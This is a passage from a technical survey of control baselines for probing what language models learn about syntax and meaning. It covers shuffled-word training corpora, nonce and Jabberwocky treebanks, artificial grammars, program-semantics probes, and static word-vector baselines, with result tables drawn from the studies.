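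The probes predicted each word's head and were scored by unlabeled attachment score (UAS), the share of words with the correct head. Unlike UUAS, UAS counts a reversed edge as an error. One version of the probe was linear and the other was a small neural network. Every model received the same ordinary English sentences, from the English Web Treebank (12,543 training sentences) and the Penn Treebank (39,832). The table gives the mean and standard deviation.

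| Training text | Web, network | Web, linear | Penn, network | Penn, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural English | 80.4 ± 0.9 | 66.3 ± 1.6 | 87.0 ± 1.5 | 66.5 ± 2.8 |
| Shuffled, blocks of 4 | 78.0 ± 2.1 | 65.6 ± 2.0 | 85.6 ± 1.1 | 66.5 ± 2.0 |
| Shuffled, blocks of 3 | 77.8 ± 3.1 | 64.9 ± 2.6 | 85.9 ± 1.0 | 66.1 ± 1.7 |
| Shuffled, blocks of 2 | 78.2 ± 0.9 | 65.0 ± 2.3 | 84.7 ± 0.6 | 64.7 ± 2.5 |
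| Shuffled, single words | 69.3 ± 6.0 | 56.2 ± 5.1 | 79.4 ± 1.0 | 57.2 ± 2.8 |
| Resampled by frequency | 74.2 ± 0.9 | 65.7 ± 7.4 | 80.1 ± 0.8 | 57.3 ± 1.4 |

On the Penn Treebank, accuracy exceeds the frequency-resampled corpus baseline by 6.9 points with the network probe and 9.2 with the linear one. On the Web Treebank, the linear probe's excess is only 0.6 points, with a standard error of about 4.3 points because the resampled models varied so much. The table doesn't include an untrained model, so it can't show how much of the baseline comes from the architecture.

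Scores rise most between the single-word shuffle and the shuffle in blocks of two. On the Penn Treebank, the linear score rises by 7.5 points, about 80% of the gap between the single-word shuffle and natural English. In the other three columns, the share is between 70% and 87%. Scores rise this much even though a corpus shuffled in blocks of two keeps only about half of the original word pairs. Most of what these probes gain from natural word order therefore seems to be available from pairs of neighbouring words. With blocks of four, the linear probe on the Penn Treebank does as well as with natural English.

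Sinha and colleagues also tried a much stronger parser instead of the probe, tested two easier tasks, and computed a summary score that combines accuracy and probe complexity across all probe settings. In the table, edge labels are grammatical relations such as subject or object, and the last three columns are for the Penn Treebank.

| Training text | Parser UAS, Web | Parser UAS, Penn | Edge labels, linear | Parts of speech, linear | Summary score |
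|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural English | 90.9 | 95.4 | 88.4 | 93.1 | 0.682 |
| Blocks of 4 | 90.9 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 92.1 | 0.683 |
| Blocks of 3 | 91.1 | 95.7 | 87.1 | 91.7 | 0.689 |
| Blocks of 2 | 91.1 | 95.7 | 86.9 | 91.8 | 0.681 |
| Single words | 91.2 | 95.9 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 0.648 |
| Resampled | 90.5 | 95.8 | 78.6 | 84.2 | 0.640 |

With the strong parser, the excess disappears, and on the Penn Treebank the model trained on natural English scores lowest. The parser has recurrent layers and compresses the model's activations to 100 numbers per word, so Sinha and colleagues suspect that it learned most of the task itself. A researcher who used only this parser would have concluded that all six training texts were equally good for learning syntax.

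Another set of probes predicted properties of whole sentences from the final layer. Probes for the depth of a sentence's tree scored 36.0% on the model trained on natural English and between 38.6% and 41.4% on the shuffled models. The shuffled models likely scored higher because their activations carry more information about sentence length, and longer sentences tend to have deeper trees. Probes predicted length with 88% to 94% accuracy from the shuffled models, compared with 79% from the natural English model.

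### Agreement tests without a probe

The same models gave very different results when the researchers tested the models' own predictions instead of training a probe. They hid one word, often a verb, and checked whether the model gave the correct form a higher probability than an incorrect one. The first column below uses Wikipedia sentences with at least one noun between subject and verb, the second uses constructed pairs of sentences, and the third uses sentences with randomly substituted words. Guessing would score 50%.

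| Training text | Wikipedia | Constructed pairs | Random substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural English | 91.2 | 88.1 | 68.7 |
| Blocks of 4 | 66.9 | 70.7 | 69.5 |
| Blocks of 3 | 64.6 | 73.8 | 66.1 |
| Blocks of 2 | 61.3 | 74.0 | 60.2 |
| Single words | 59.0 | 70.7 | 68.1 |
| Resampled | 65.4 | 50.1 | 60.9 |

Natural English scores 24 points higher than blocks of four on the Wikipedia sentences, although the linear probe showed no difference between the two on the Penn Treebank. The third column is too noisy to support a conclusion, because its standard deviation is 11.6 points for natural English and 24.3 for the resampled corpus.

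The constructed pairs help explain the gap. When the verb directly follows its subject, the model trained on blocks of four chooses the right verb form 89% of the time, close to the 95% for the model trained on natural English. When a relative clause separates them, as in "the senators that the aide knows are tired", its accuracy drops to 61%, while the natural English model still reaches 90%. A model that had learned local patterns but no tree structure should behave this way.

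Accuracy alone can make a weak model look better than it is. The original Wikipedia test contained more singular verbs than plural ones, so a model that always preferred the singular would have beaten chance. The researchers balanced the two, but the resampled model still scored 76% on the sentences with four intervening nouns. On those sentences, its average difference in probability between the right and wrong forms was zero to two decimal places, compared with about 22 percentage points for natural English.

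The probes may have shown so little of this because they could learn from thousands of annotated sentences how English words attach to each other, whereas the agreement tests provide no such training. Unfamiliar text may also have lowered the null-trained models' scores on the agreement tests.

### How word order leaked into the null corpora

Sinha and colleagues concluded that statistics about which words occur together explain most of RoBERTa's success. Their models also did well on ordinary language tasks after fine-tuning. On the tasks scored by accuracy, the single-word shuffle lowered the average score by only 3.3 points. In 2022, Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues replied in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* that the shuffled corpora still contained traces of word order.

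They first trained a linear classifier to predict from two words' activations which one came first in an unshuffled sentence. With 10,000 training examples, it was right 80% of the time for the model trained on natural English and 72% for the model trained on the single-word shuffle. It was at chance for a model trained without position embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position. This is partly because the first two models receive the positions as input. But if the order of shuffled text were completely uninformative, training on it would do little to preserve those positions through all the model's layers.

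One reason is that RoBERTa splits many words into pieces, and Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words before this split. If "moonflowers" becomes "moon" and "flowers", the two pieces stay together and in order wherever the word is moved. The model can therefore learn that adjacent tokens belong together. Abdou and colleagues found that the model trained on shuffled text tended to attend to neighbouring tokens from its lowest layers onwards.

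Abdou and colleagues also trained small models, each for a day on one GPU, with 100,000 sentences from books. Shuffling the sentences after splitting words into pieces reduced these traces, but the position embeddings still retained some structure. Sentence length appears to be the cause. Some words are typical of short sentences, such as "thank" in "thank you", and a word that occurs only in short sentences can never be the 25th token. A word's identity therefore carries some information about its position even after shuffling.

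Two more small models supported this explanation. For the first, the researchers shuffled tokens across the whole corpus but kept the sentence lengths. This broke the link between words and sentence length, and the structure in the position embeddings disappeared. For the second, they sampled words from one frequency table for short sentences and another for long ones, and some of the structure came back.

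Shuffling also leaves some adjacent word pairs intact by chance, especially in short sentences. A random shuffle of N words preserves each pair with probability 1/N, which is 5% for 20 words and 20% for five. The rule that no word may keep its place makes this worse in the shortest sentences. For example, "I love you" has only two permitted orders, "love you I" and "you I love", and each keeps one of the two original pairs.

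The published details suggest two further leaks. In the samples of shuffled text, capital letters and punctuation stay attached to their words, so "They" in the middle of a sentence must have come first, and a word with a full stop must have come last. Sinha and colleagues also used the same random seed for every sentence, so all sentences of a given length may have been shuffled the same way, which a model might learn to reverse. They trained another model with varying seeds and found similar results on most language tasks, but did not report dependency-probe scores for it.

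These leaks give a null-trained model information that it should not have, which tends to raise the baseline and shrink the excess accuracy. If a model trained on natural English still clearly outperforms it, the leaks make that result more convincing. But they weaken the opposite claim, that word statistics without any order are enough, because the null corpora contained some order. The amount of order also matters, since even a habit of joining neighbouring words would help a dependency probe considerably.

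Abdou and colleagues split probe accuracy by the distance between linked words. The model trained on text with individual words shuffled came closest to the model trained on natural English when the linked words were adjacent. Without position embeddings, the gap between the two grew almost linearly with distance. This fits a model that learned about adjacency and little else about word order.

A model might also guess the original order from the words alone, though not with certainty, as a reader can with "mouse the chased cat the". *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) concludes that the preceding tokens carry almost as much information about the next word without their order as with it. Sinha and colleagues anticipated this objection, and argue that a model that reconstructs order in this way recovers only the most likely order, whereas syntax depends on the actual one.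 For example, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words.

### What later studies changed

The dispute was partly about the choice of tasks. Abdou and colleagues found larger losses on tasks that depend more on context. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, accuracy fell from 62.9% for natural English to 55.7% for the single-word shuffle, and guessing would give about 50%. On one reading-comprehension test, the score fell from 73.5 to 61.1.

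*Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) tested the same family of models on word analogies and again found only slight differences between training on natural text and training on shuffled text, with some favoring natural text and others shuffled text. It lists three possible explanations: the tasks may not need word order, the models may not rely on it much, or the shuffling may leave the essential order intact. It notes that none of these had been widely validated.

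A more recent approach changes only function words, such as "the", "in" and "is", which help a learner identify phrases. Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, trained GPT-2 from scratch on versions of English Wikipedia altered in this way. One version replaces each function word with a random one in the same position. In another, the next word determines which function word appears, so the function word carries only local information. A third keeps the function words but moves them away from the edges of phrases. All three keep the original content words and sentence lengths.

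These are only partial null languages, because the content words keep their English order, but they show which cues matter. Natural English gave the highest accuracy on a filtered version of the BLiMP sentence pairs, averaged over three runs. Every alteration lowered accuracy significantly except one that reduced the function words to five, one for each grammatical category. Removing all function words lowered it the most.

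Yang and colleagues also trained a 5-gram model on each version. The 5-gram models consistently scored lower than the transformers. When the next word determined the function word, which made the local statistics more regular, the 5-gram models did better than on natural English and the transformers did worse. Because 5-gram models can use only local statistics and transformers can use more, this is evidence that the transformers' advantage doesn't come from short word sequences alone. However, the score measures behaviour, not what a probe can recover.

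### Surface cues in the test sentences

A model that can't represent hierarchy may still pass a test designed to detect it. Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, showed this with a test based on priming, the tendency of people to find a sentence less surprising after reading others with the same structure. In the original study, Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019) briefly trained recurrent networks called LSTMs on 20 sentences of one type, then measured how much less surprising new sentences of that type were to the networks than sentences of other types. The networks appeared to distinguish the seven types, which included several kinds of relative clause.

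Kodner and Gupta repeated the test with n-gram models that used sequences of up to four words. The effect went in the expected direction for six of the seven types and was statistically significant for five of those. These models do not represent relative clauses, but they do capture word pairs such as "that the", which appears in "the cake that the baker baked" but not in "the baker that baked the cake".

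The second baseline used the original LSTMs, already trained on ordinary English, and scrambled only the 20 priming sentences. Here too, six of the seven types showed a significant effect. This baseline is weaker evidence than the first, because the networks may have learned syntax from their training. But it does show that the vocabulary of the priming sentences was enough to produce the effect.

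Both baselines had smaller effects than the original networks, and the n-gram effects were about a tenth the size of those from scrambled priming. But the original study counted a significant difference of any size as success, so the baselines passed too. If it had reported the excess over an n-gram model, readers could have seen how much larger the networks' effects were.

Alleman, Mamou and colleagues controlled for surface cues more carefully in *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure* (2021). They gave ordinary and rearranged sentences to BERT and four related models, put the activations for each rearranged sentence back in the original word order, and measured how much they differed from the activations for the ordinary sentence. The models had trained only on normal text.

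Some of the rearrangements swapped two neighbouring words. In "the old farmer sold two horses", swapping "old" and "farmer" stays within a phrase, while swapping "farmer" and "sold" crosses a phrase boundary. Both swaps move two words by one place, but swaps across a boundary changed BERT's activations more, and the change grew with the distance between the two words in the syntax tree. Swapping two longer spans changed the activations less when both were complete phrases than when they were other spans of the same length. In untrained models, the changes were the same for all types of swap and in all layers, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the pattern.

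Words in the same phrase also tend to occur together more often, so Alleman and colleagues checked whether this could explain the result. They measured how much more often each pair occurred than its separate word frequencies would predict. The difference between swaps within and across phrases remained for both strongly and weakly associated pairs.

They also linked the changes in the activations to a probe for tree distance. Across layers and types of swap, larger changes went with larger losses in the probe's ability to predict the distances, and the relationship was steepest for the swaps that crossed the most phrase boundaries. The relationship was weak for parts of speech. This suggests that the swaps affected information about the tree in particular, rather than just making the activations worse in general.

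The control covers word pairs but not longer sequences. A model that had learned only common three-word sequences might respond more strongly to "old sold farmer", produced by swapping "farmer" and "sold", than to "the farmer old". Running the same sentences through a null-trained model could settle this. Alleman and colleagues suggest repeating their tests on the shuffled RoBERTa models to see whether those respond less to phrase boundaries.

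### A hierarchical source and a flat one

Rohweder and colleagues (2026) removed hierarchy from the source that generates the text instead of scrambling the text. Their smaller experiment used sequences of 128 tokens, divided into 16 segments of eight. Each sequence had one of four global states, and each segment had one of 16 local states. The first six tokens in a segment gave evidence about its local state, the seventh was a fixed cue, and the eighth depended on both the local and global states. In the flat source, the eighth token depended only on the local state.

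They trained ten pairs of small transformers, one of each pair on each source, and looked for three mechanisms known from large language models:

- An induction head is a part of the network that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it.
- A function vector is an activation that summarises a pattern in the earlier text and reproduces its effect when added elsewhere.
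- The Hydra effect is the tendency of later parts of a network to compensate when an earlier part is switched off.

All three were clearly stronger in the models trained on the hierarchical source. The effect sizes ranged from 1.82 to 4.46 standard deviations of the differences between paired models, and all p-values were below 0.001. The Hydra effect was clear only when the researchers switched off single attention heads. When they switched off whole layers, it was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

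The result for function vectors was almost inevitable. The researchers measure them by extracting an activation from the earlier segments and testing whether it helps predict the last token. In the flat source, the earlier segments contain no information about that token, so a model has nothing useful to extract.

The two sources also differ in their local statistics, not only in hierarchy, and this could account for part of the difference between the models. In both, 80% of the eighth token's probability comes from the token preferences of the global states. The hierarchical source weights those states by how often they occur with the local state, whereas the flat source weights all four equally, so the link between the evidence and the eighth token is much weaker in the flat source. If a local state occurs with its usual global state 85% of the time, the tokens typical of that global state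 get 68% of the probability (0.8 × 0.85) in the hierarchical source but only 20% (0.8 × 0.25) in the flat one.

### A probe score without its null counterpart

The larger experiment comes closest to testing a structural probe. Rohweder and colleagues trained two 17-million-parameter transformers on 10 billion tokens each, one on text from an artificial grammar and the other on text from an n-gram process. The grammar builds documents from sections, paragraphs and sentences. A simple statement has a subject, a verb and an object, and a connector can join two statements. The structural probe reached a UUAS of about 0.9 in the middle layers of the grammar-trained model.

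The paper reports no UUAS for the model trained on n-gram text, so nobody can calculate the excess accuracy. The probe's score rose sharply during training, which rules out the architecture as the main source of the 0.9, but it is unclear how much of the rise came from local statistics. Subjects, verbs, objects and connectors have separate vocabularies in this grammar, so a model that had learned only which classes follow each other could probably recover many of the edges.

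An n-gram score would not have settled the matter either, because the n-gram corpus was not fitted to the grammar's output. It has its own formula, in which token number t follows a history h with a probability proportional to

1 / (t + 1)^α

Each history has its own exponent α, which is at least 1.2. As the formula is written, token 0 is the most likely continuation of every history, and the history affects only how much more likely it is than the other tokens. With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, token 0 has a probability of about 23% when α is 1.2 and about 61% when α is 2.

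The grammar produces very different frequencies. Some subjects are much more common than others within a document, but the ranking is random for each document, so each of the roughly 300 subjects makes up only about 0.1% of the tokens in the whole corpus. Sentence lengths differ too, since the grammar's shortest statement has three words and the n-gram sentences have at least ten. With these settings, the two corpora don't match even at order 1, although the paper describes them as similar in token distribution and short-range dependencies. The list of settings also gives no value for n.

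The changing rankings create another difference between the corpora. A model can predict the grammar's text better by tracking which words are common in the current document, but this doesn't help it predict the n-gram text. The induction heads in the grammar-trained model could have formed in response to the changing rankings as much as to the nesting of phrases.

A properly matched version would sample its null corpus from the n-gram counts of the grammar's own output, and it would be fairly simple to run. Training took Rohweder and colleagues about a day on four GPUs. At that rate, 19 null replicates would take about 1,800 GPU-hours, less than half the maximum for a single RoBERTa run in the 2021 experiment.

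## Null languages that keep grammar and remove meaning

The null languages described so far lose the syntax tree and keep some of the word sequences. A null language can instead keep each sentence's tree and replace its words, so that the sentence is grammatical but meaningless. Researchers who use probes call these nonce sentences. The best-known example is "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", which the linguist Noam Chomsky gave in 1957.

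If a researcher swaps each noun for another noun, each verb for another verb and so on, the sentence keeps its length, its sequence of parts of speech, its gold tree and the distances between linked words. The swaps change which words occur together. Such a language has a matching order of 1 at best when counted in words, but it matches the target at every order when counted in parts of speech.

### How meaning can help a syntactic probe

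"She ate pizza with friends" and "She ate pizza with olives" have the same parts of speech but different trees. "Friends" attaches to "ate", while "olives" attaches to "pizza". A probe that gets both right may rely on the model's activations encoding that olives are a topping. Meaning can also help with easier edges. If the activations for "farmer" and "sold" encode that farmers often sell things, a probe can link the two words without any information about subjects and verbs. An n-gram null controls for this only when the words are close together, but a nonce sentence removes the clue at any distance.

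The pizza example also shows why some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. If a random noun replaces "olives" and the sentence keeps its gold tree, even a perfect parser can only guess where the noun attaches. A lower score on nonce sentences therefore doesn't always mean that the model or the probe is at fault.

Most studies of this kind use one model and one probe, both trained on ordinary text, and change only the test sentences. A high score on nonce sentences, which are grammatical but meaningless, supports the claim that the model learned syntax, because meaning can't have produced the score. That claim is weakened, however, if a model trained on a null language also scores high.

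A probe for meaning needs a null language that keeps the grammar. Suppose a probe uses a model's activations to predict whether a character in a story is in pain, and we compare its score on the original text with its score on a scrambled version. Scrambling damages grammar as well as meaning, so a better score on the original could come from either. If both texts have the same grammar, only meaning is left to explain the difference.

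### Pseudowords in a treebank

In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell built their nonce sentences from pseudowords, invented words that look like English, and called the results Jabberwocky sentences after Lewis Carroll's poem. They started from a database of 358,534 one-syllable pseudowords and used a subset that an earlier researcher had checked for plausibility. They then used hand-written rules to add regular English endings, which gave 1,361 words, or 2,377 counting each grammatical use separately.

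They then took the test sentences of the English Web Treebank and replaced each word for which they had a pseudoword of the same detailed grammatical class, such as plural noun or third-person present-tense verb. They left function words unchanged.

The researchers trained two probes on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. They scored Hewitt and Manning's structural probe by the rank correlation between predicted and gold distances. The perceptron probe also predicts distances, but it is trained only to produce the right spanning tree, so they scored it by UUAS.

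On the Jabberwocky sentences, the perceptron probe lost an average of 15.4 UUAS points across the three models. All three still beat the baselines. BERT, for example, was 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that combined fixed word vectors with position embeddings.

For the structural probe, the strongest simple baseline was a "majority tree", made up of the edges that occur most often at each position in training sentences of the same length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037 (53%), and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017 (77%). GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the chain baseline's 0.584.

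How large BERT's loss looks depends on the baseline, as it does with normalised scores. The 53% is the share of its lead over the majority tree that BERT lost. The majority tree ignores the words, so it scores the same on both sets of sentences, and any drop in BERT's score reduces its lead by the same amount. BERT's correlation fell by only 0.041. Since the chain scored 0.584 and the majority tree apparently scored a little more, BERT must have started above 0.66, so it lost at most about 6% of its score.

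Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about whether BERT encodes syntax. They point out that the probes may be at fault, because they were trained on ordinary sentences and may have learned to use meaning when it was available. Training the probes on Jabberwocky sentences as well would be a fairer test, but the researchers did not have enough pseudowords for that.

They also warn that a high score would not prove much, because undirected trees without labels are a very simplified version of syntax. Five words can form only 125 such trees, and some are far more common than others. With directions and 36 possible labels, there are more than a billion possible trees.

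### Real words in the wrong sentences

In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2024) instead replaced content words with other real words, in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian. Each replacement must occur elsewhere in the treebank in the same syntactic context, with the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same kinds of dependents. For example, a verb with a subject and an object is replaced by another verb that can take both. "The service was friendly and fast" becomes "The interior was nuclear and fresh".

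Other rules are specific to each language. In English, "an apple" has to become "a bicycle", not "an bicycle". In French, adjectives that come before the noun replace only other adjectives that come before the noun. The Russian sentences still contain some case errors because the program does not check which case a verb requires.

Native speakers judged 78% of the sampled English nonce sentences grammatical, compared with 36% of those made by an older method that matched words only by part of speech and form. In German, the figures were 73% and 10%. The samples were small (39 English and 153 German sentences), but the differences are large.

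Arps and colleagues recovered the trees with DepProbe, a pair of linear maps. One predicts each word's grammatical relation to its head, and the other predicts distances between words, as a structural probe does. Together they give a directed, labelled tree. They trained DepProbe on representations of ordinary sentences from the multilingual models mBERT, which fills in blanks, and mGPT, which predicts the next token. The table gives the UAS, the share of words with the correct head. The "lead" is mBERT's score minus the score of a probe on mBERT's context-free word vectors, calculated here from the published scores.

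| Language | mBERT, ordinary | mBERT, nonce | Lead, ordinary | Lead, nonce | mGPT, ordinary | mGPT, nonce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 63.1 | 55.8 | 19.8 | 18.3 | 59.5 | 46.9 |
| English | 74.2 | 70.4 | 28.6 | 28.3 | 58.9 | 53.4 |
| French | 76.0 | 71.6 | 27.8 | 26.4 | 69.6 | 63.4 |
| German | 84.4 | 81.0 | 34.7 | 36.8 | 84.2 | 77.4 |
| Russian | 75.4 | 72.2 | 28.8 | 28.9 | 75.6 | 70.2 |

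The models kept 79% to 96% of their scores. More surprisingly, mBERT's lead over its own word vectors hardly changed, because the word-vector probe lost about as much as the probe on the full model. The advantage mBERT gains from reading words in context seems to depend very little on whether the sentence makes sense.

mGPT lost more than mBERT in every language. It reads from left to right, so when a word's head comes later in the sentence, the word's activation contains no information about it. Arps and colleagues suggest that this one-sided context explains the larger losses. The familiar combinations of words in ordinary text may partly make up for it.

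### Why one fall is four times the other

The two studies are roughly comparable because Arps and colleagues also tested the smaller versions of RoBERTa and GPT-2 on the same English treebank. Each model lost 3.6 points of UAS, while the average drop in the pseudoword study was 15.4 points of UUAS. The probes and scores differ, but those differences probably aren't large enough to explain a fourfold gap.

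A more likely cause is that a pseudoword removes grammatical information as well as meaning. A reader who knows the verb "devour" knows that it needs an object, but cannot know whether an invented verb does. The ending of an invented word may not even show whether it is a noun or a verb, since "-s" can mark either. Replacing "devour" with "inspect" changes the meaning but keeps this grammatical information.

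In one of their extra experiments, Arps and colleagues replaced words by part of speech and language-specific rules alone, ignoring the words' syntactic contexts. The English score fell to 66.0, compared with 70.4 when the replacements also respected those contexts. Ignoring context accounted for more than half of the total loss of 8.2 points. In German, it added only 1.3 points to the loss. They attribute the difference to English relying more on word position to show grammatical relations.

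How the probes handled words that the model splits into pieces may also have contributed. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell gave their probes only the activation of the first piece, while Arps and colleagues averaged the activations of all the pieces. If GPT-2 splits the invented verb "florped" into "fl" and "orped", it computes the activation for "fl" before it reaches the ending, so the probe never receives the evidence that this is a past-tense verb. BERT reads in both directions, so it does not have this problem. This difference may partly explain why GPT-2 fell below the baselines.

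The smaller fall is therefore the better estimate of how much these probes rely on word meaning, though it may be too low. Few verbs occur with exactly the same kinds of dependents, so the program found replacements for only 59% of the English verbs. It left the rest unchanged, which preserved some of their meaning.

### The objection that nonce sentences are merely unfamiliar

Sentences like "The interior was nuclear and fresh" are rare in ordinary training text. A model might represent any unusual text less well, and the probe would then lose accuracy even if it never used meaning. Arps and colleagues confirmed that the nonce sentences are unusual, since at least three quarters of them were harder for each of the two models to predict than the originals.

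Their untrained baseline offers some evidence against this explanation. They ran the same probe on a copy of mBERT with entirely random weights. No text is more familiar than any other to such a network, yet its English score fell by 2.9 points, compared with 3.8 for the trained model. Its German score fell by 5.2 points, compared with 3.4. So at least some of the loss must have another cause. One possibility is that the probe itself learned from its training sentences how particular words tend to attach. The untrained scores were much lower to begin with, though, so their falls can't simply be subtracted from the trained model's.

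Another way to address the objection is to test whether a model uses the same internal parts for grammar when the words are strange. Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025) did this in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, using six models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They wrote 18 small grammars in English, Italian and Japanese. Half followed the hierarchical rules of the language, as in "a woman reads a chapter". The other half followed rules based on word position that no human language uses, such as making "doesn't" the fifth word, as in "a woman reads a doesn't chapter".

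Each model received ten labelled examples and then classified a new sentence by whether it followed the rule. To find the neurons that mattered, the researchers paired each sentence with a slightly altered version with the opposite answer. For every neuron, they estimated how far the model's output would shift between "Yes" and "No" if that neuron took the value it had for the altered sentence. They kept the top 1% of neurons for each grammar.

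Two hierarchical grammars shared many more of these neurons than a hierarchical grammar and a linear one did. Replacing the activations of neurons in the hierarchical set with their averages lowered accuracy mainly on hierarchical grammars. This selectivity was missing in Llama 2 and the smallest Qwen 2 model, and inconsistent for Japanese.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues replaced every English word with a fixed invented word to rule out the possibility that the result only reflected the difference between familiar sentences and strange ones, such as "a woman reads a doesn't chapter". Largely the same neurons mattered for hierarchical English and for the hierarchical nonce grammars. Disabling the English set also selectively lowered accuracy on the hierarchical nonce sentences. Unfamiliar words do not seem to make the models switch to different mechanisms.

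This answers only part of the objection. The activations may be noisier even if the same neurons produce them, and the models' accuracy on the nonce grammars was closer to chance. The models also had to make a yes-or-no judgement, not recover a tree.

The experiment may not have required hierarchy either. The researchers made each ungrammatical example for the hierarchical grammars by swapping the last two words, as in "a woman reads chapter a". In English, this always leaves an article at the end of the sentence, which a bigram model could detect. The experiment is therefore better evidence about unfamiliar words than about hierarchical structure.

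### Training on redrawn words

Training a model only on nonce text avoids the problem of unfamiliarity. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained such models as controls in a study of how training text affects the match between language models and the human brain. For one null corpus, Parra took the target corpus, TinyStories, and replaced every content word with one drawn at random from all occurrences of the same part of speech. This preserves each word's frequency and each sentence's sequence of parts of speech, but words no longer occur in meaningful combinations.

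Parra shuffled the words within each sentence both with and without this change, so the four versions of the corpus separate the effects of word order and word choice. The example sentences below are invented. The last column gives the average scores, two of which are calculated from the published differences.

| Word order | Content words | Example | Brain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Original | the old farmer sold two horses | 0.107 |
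| Shuffled | Original | sold horses the two farmer old | 0.103 |
| Intact | Redrawn | the happy boat opened two birds | 0.100 |
| Shuffled | Redrawn | opened birds the two boat happy | 0.096 |

Parra ran 243 English sentences through each model and used regression to predict the brain activity of people who had read the same sentences in a scanner. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity on sentences not used to fit the regression, so it does not measure probe accuracy. Each version of the corpus had three training runs of 500 million tokens.

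Neither change alone lowered the score by a statistically detectable amount, and both together lowered it by only 0.011. For scale, the main experiment's scores, averaged over all layers, were 0.122 for TinyStories and 0.064 for random weights. Three runs per version are too few to show that the small differences are zero. Even so, because the score falls so little when the text loses its word order and word combinations, we can learn little about either from it.

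Parra also trained models on a version that replaced each content word with a fixed pseudoword. These models scored 0.115, no worse than those trained on the original text. This version is not a null for meaning, although it looks like nonsense to an English reader. Each pseudoword occurs in exactly the contexts of the word it replaced, so a model can still learn everything it could have learned from the original word combinations. The same is true of any one-to-one relabelling. Removing word co-occurrence requires replacements that vary from one occurrence to the next, as they do when words are redrawn.

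These four corpora would suit a structural probe well. The models could all be tested on the same ordinary English sentences with gold trees. The difference in probe accuracy between the models trained on original and redrawn words, both with intact order, would show how much of that accuracy depends on having learned which words go together. It would be better to redraw words within syntactic contexts, as Arps and colleagues did, because matching by part of speech alone can produce sentences like "the boat slept two birds".

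### Programs whose instructions change meaning

A program's meaning is easier to define than an English sentence's, because it consists of what happens when the program runs. Jin and Rinard took advantage of this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023). They trained a language model on programs, each preceded by examples of its inputs and outputs, then probed the model's activations for information about the programs' meaning.

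A probe might succeed here even if the model encoded only the text of the program. If the activations encoded which instructions had occurred so far, the probe could learn from its own training data what each instruction does and compute the result itself. To test for this, Jin and Rinard kept the programs the same but changed what their instructions mean.

Suppose a robot on a grid faces north and the program is "left, move". Normally the robot turns west and then moves one square west. If the two instructions swap meanings, it moves one square north and then turns west. The program and the model's activations are the same in both cases, but the correct answer is different. The researcher trains one probe to predict the normal outcomes and another to predict the altered ones. If the activations encoded only the text, both probes would have to compute the outcomes from it and should do about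 equally well. If the probe for the normal outcomes did clearly better, that would suggest the model had already computed part of those outcomes.

This is an extreme case of a null language because the programs are identical in both conditions. Their statistics therefore match at every order, and no statistic of the program text can explain a difference between the probes. This control also improves on fixed random labels for words, because the altered outcome, like the normal one, depends on the whole sequence of instructions.

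The new meanings should be hard for a probe to derive from the original ones. If "left" and "right" swap meanings, for example, a robot that starts out facing north ends up in the mirror image of its normal position. A linear probe could then succeed on the altered task by reading the normal position from the activations and reversing the sign of one coordinate. This would work because the model had learned the original meanings, but the control would make it look as if the probe had computed the position by itself. The two sets of meanings should also be about equally hard for a probe to learn, which a researcher could check on an untrained model.

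Jin and Rinard conclude that a language model can learn what programs mean by predicting the next token. They found that, in the second half of training, the model's activations held more information about meaning as the model got better at writing correct programs for new specifications. The activations also held information about instructions the model had not yet written.

### A baseline from word associations alone

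The meanings of English words are harder to reassign cleanly than those of a small programming language. For probes that look for facts about the world, a simpler control is to measure how well word associations predict those facts without a language model. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) did this for four published results by replacing the language models' activations with static word vectors such as GloVe, which reflect only which words tend to occur together. Each name or sentence was represented by the average of its words' vectors, so word order and grammar had no effect.

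Unlike nonce sentences, this baseline keeps meaning and removes grammar, so it can't show that a model's advantage comes from meaning rather than grammar. It is meant to measure how much of the score needs neither grammar nor context.

Two of the four results came from Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), who predicted the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from the activations of Llama 2. Barenholtz repeated the analysis on their 39,585 places and 37,539 people. The table gives R², the share of variation that a linear probe explains on new items. The ranges cover latitude and longitude and, in the first row, different sets of word vectors.

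| What the probe reads | Coordinates of places | Year of death |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 0.50–0.59 | 0.42–0.57 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76–0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Word associations alone thus explain about half of the variation. This is because the names of places further east have vectors closer to British spellings such as "organising", and the names of places further west have vectors closer to the names of American universities.

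Averaged word vectors also mix up different people and places with similar names. Barenholtz therefore tried vectors trained separately for each Wikipedia article, so that each represents one known person or place. On the items with such a vector, these explained 0.79 of the variation in coordinates, about the same as Pythia, and 0.80 in year of death, close to Llama 2's 0.82. They had an advantage over the language models because the person or place did not have to be identified from the name, and because their training text was Wikipedia, also the source of the datasets.

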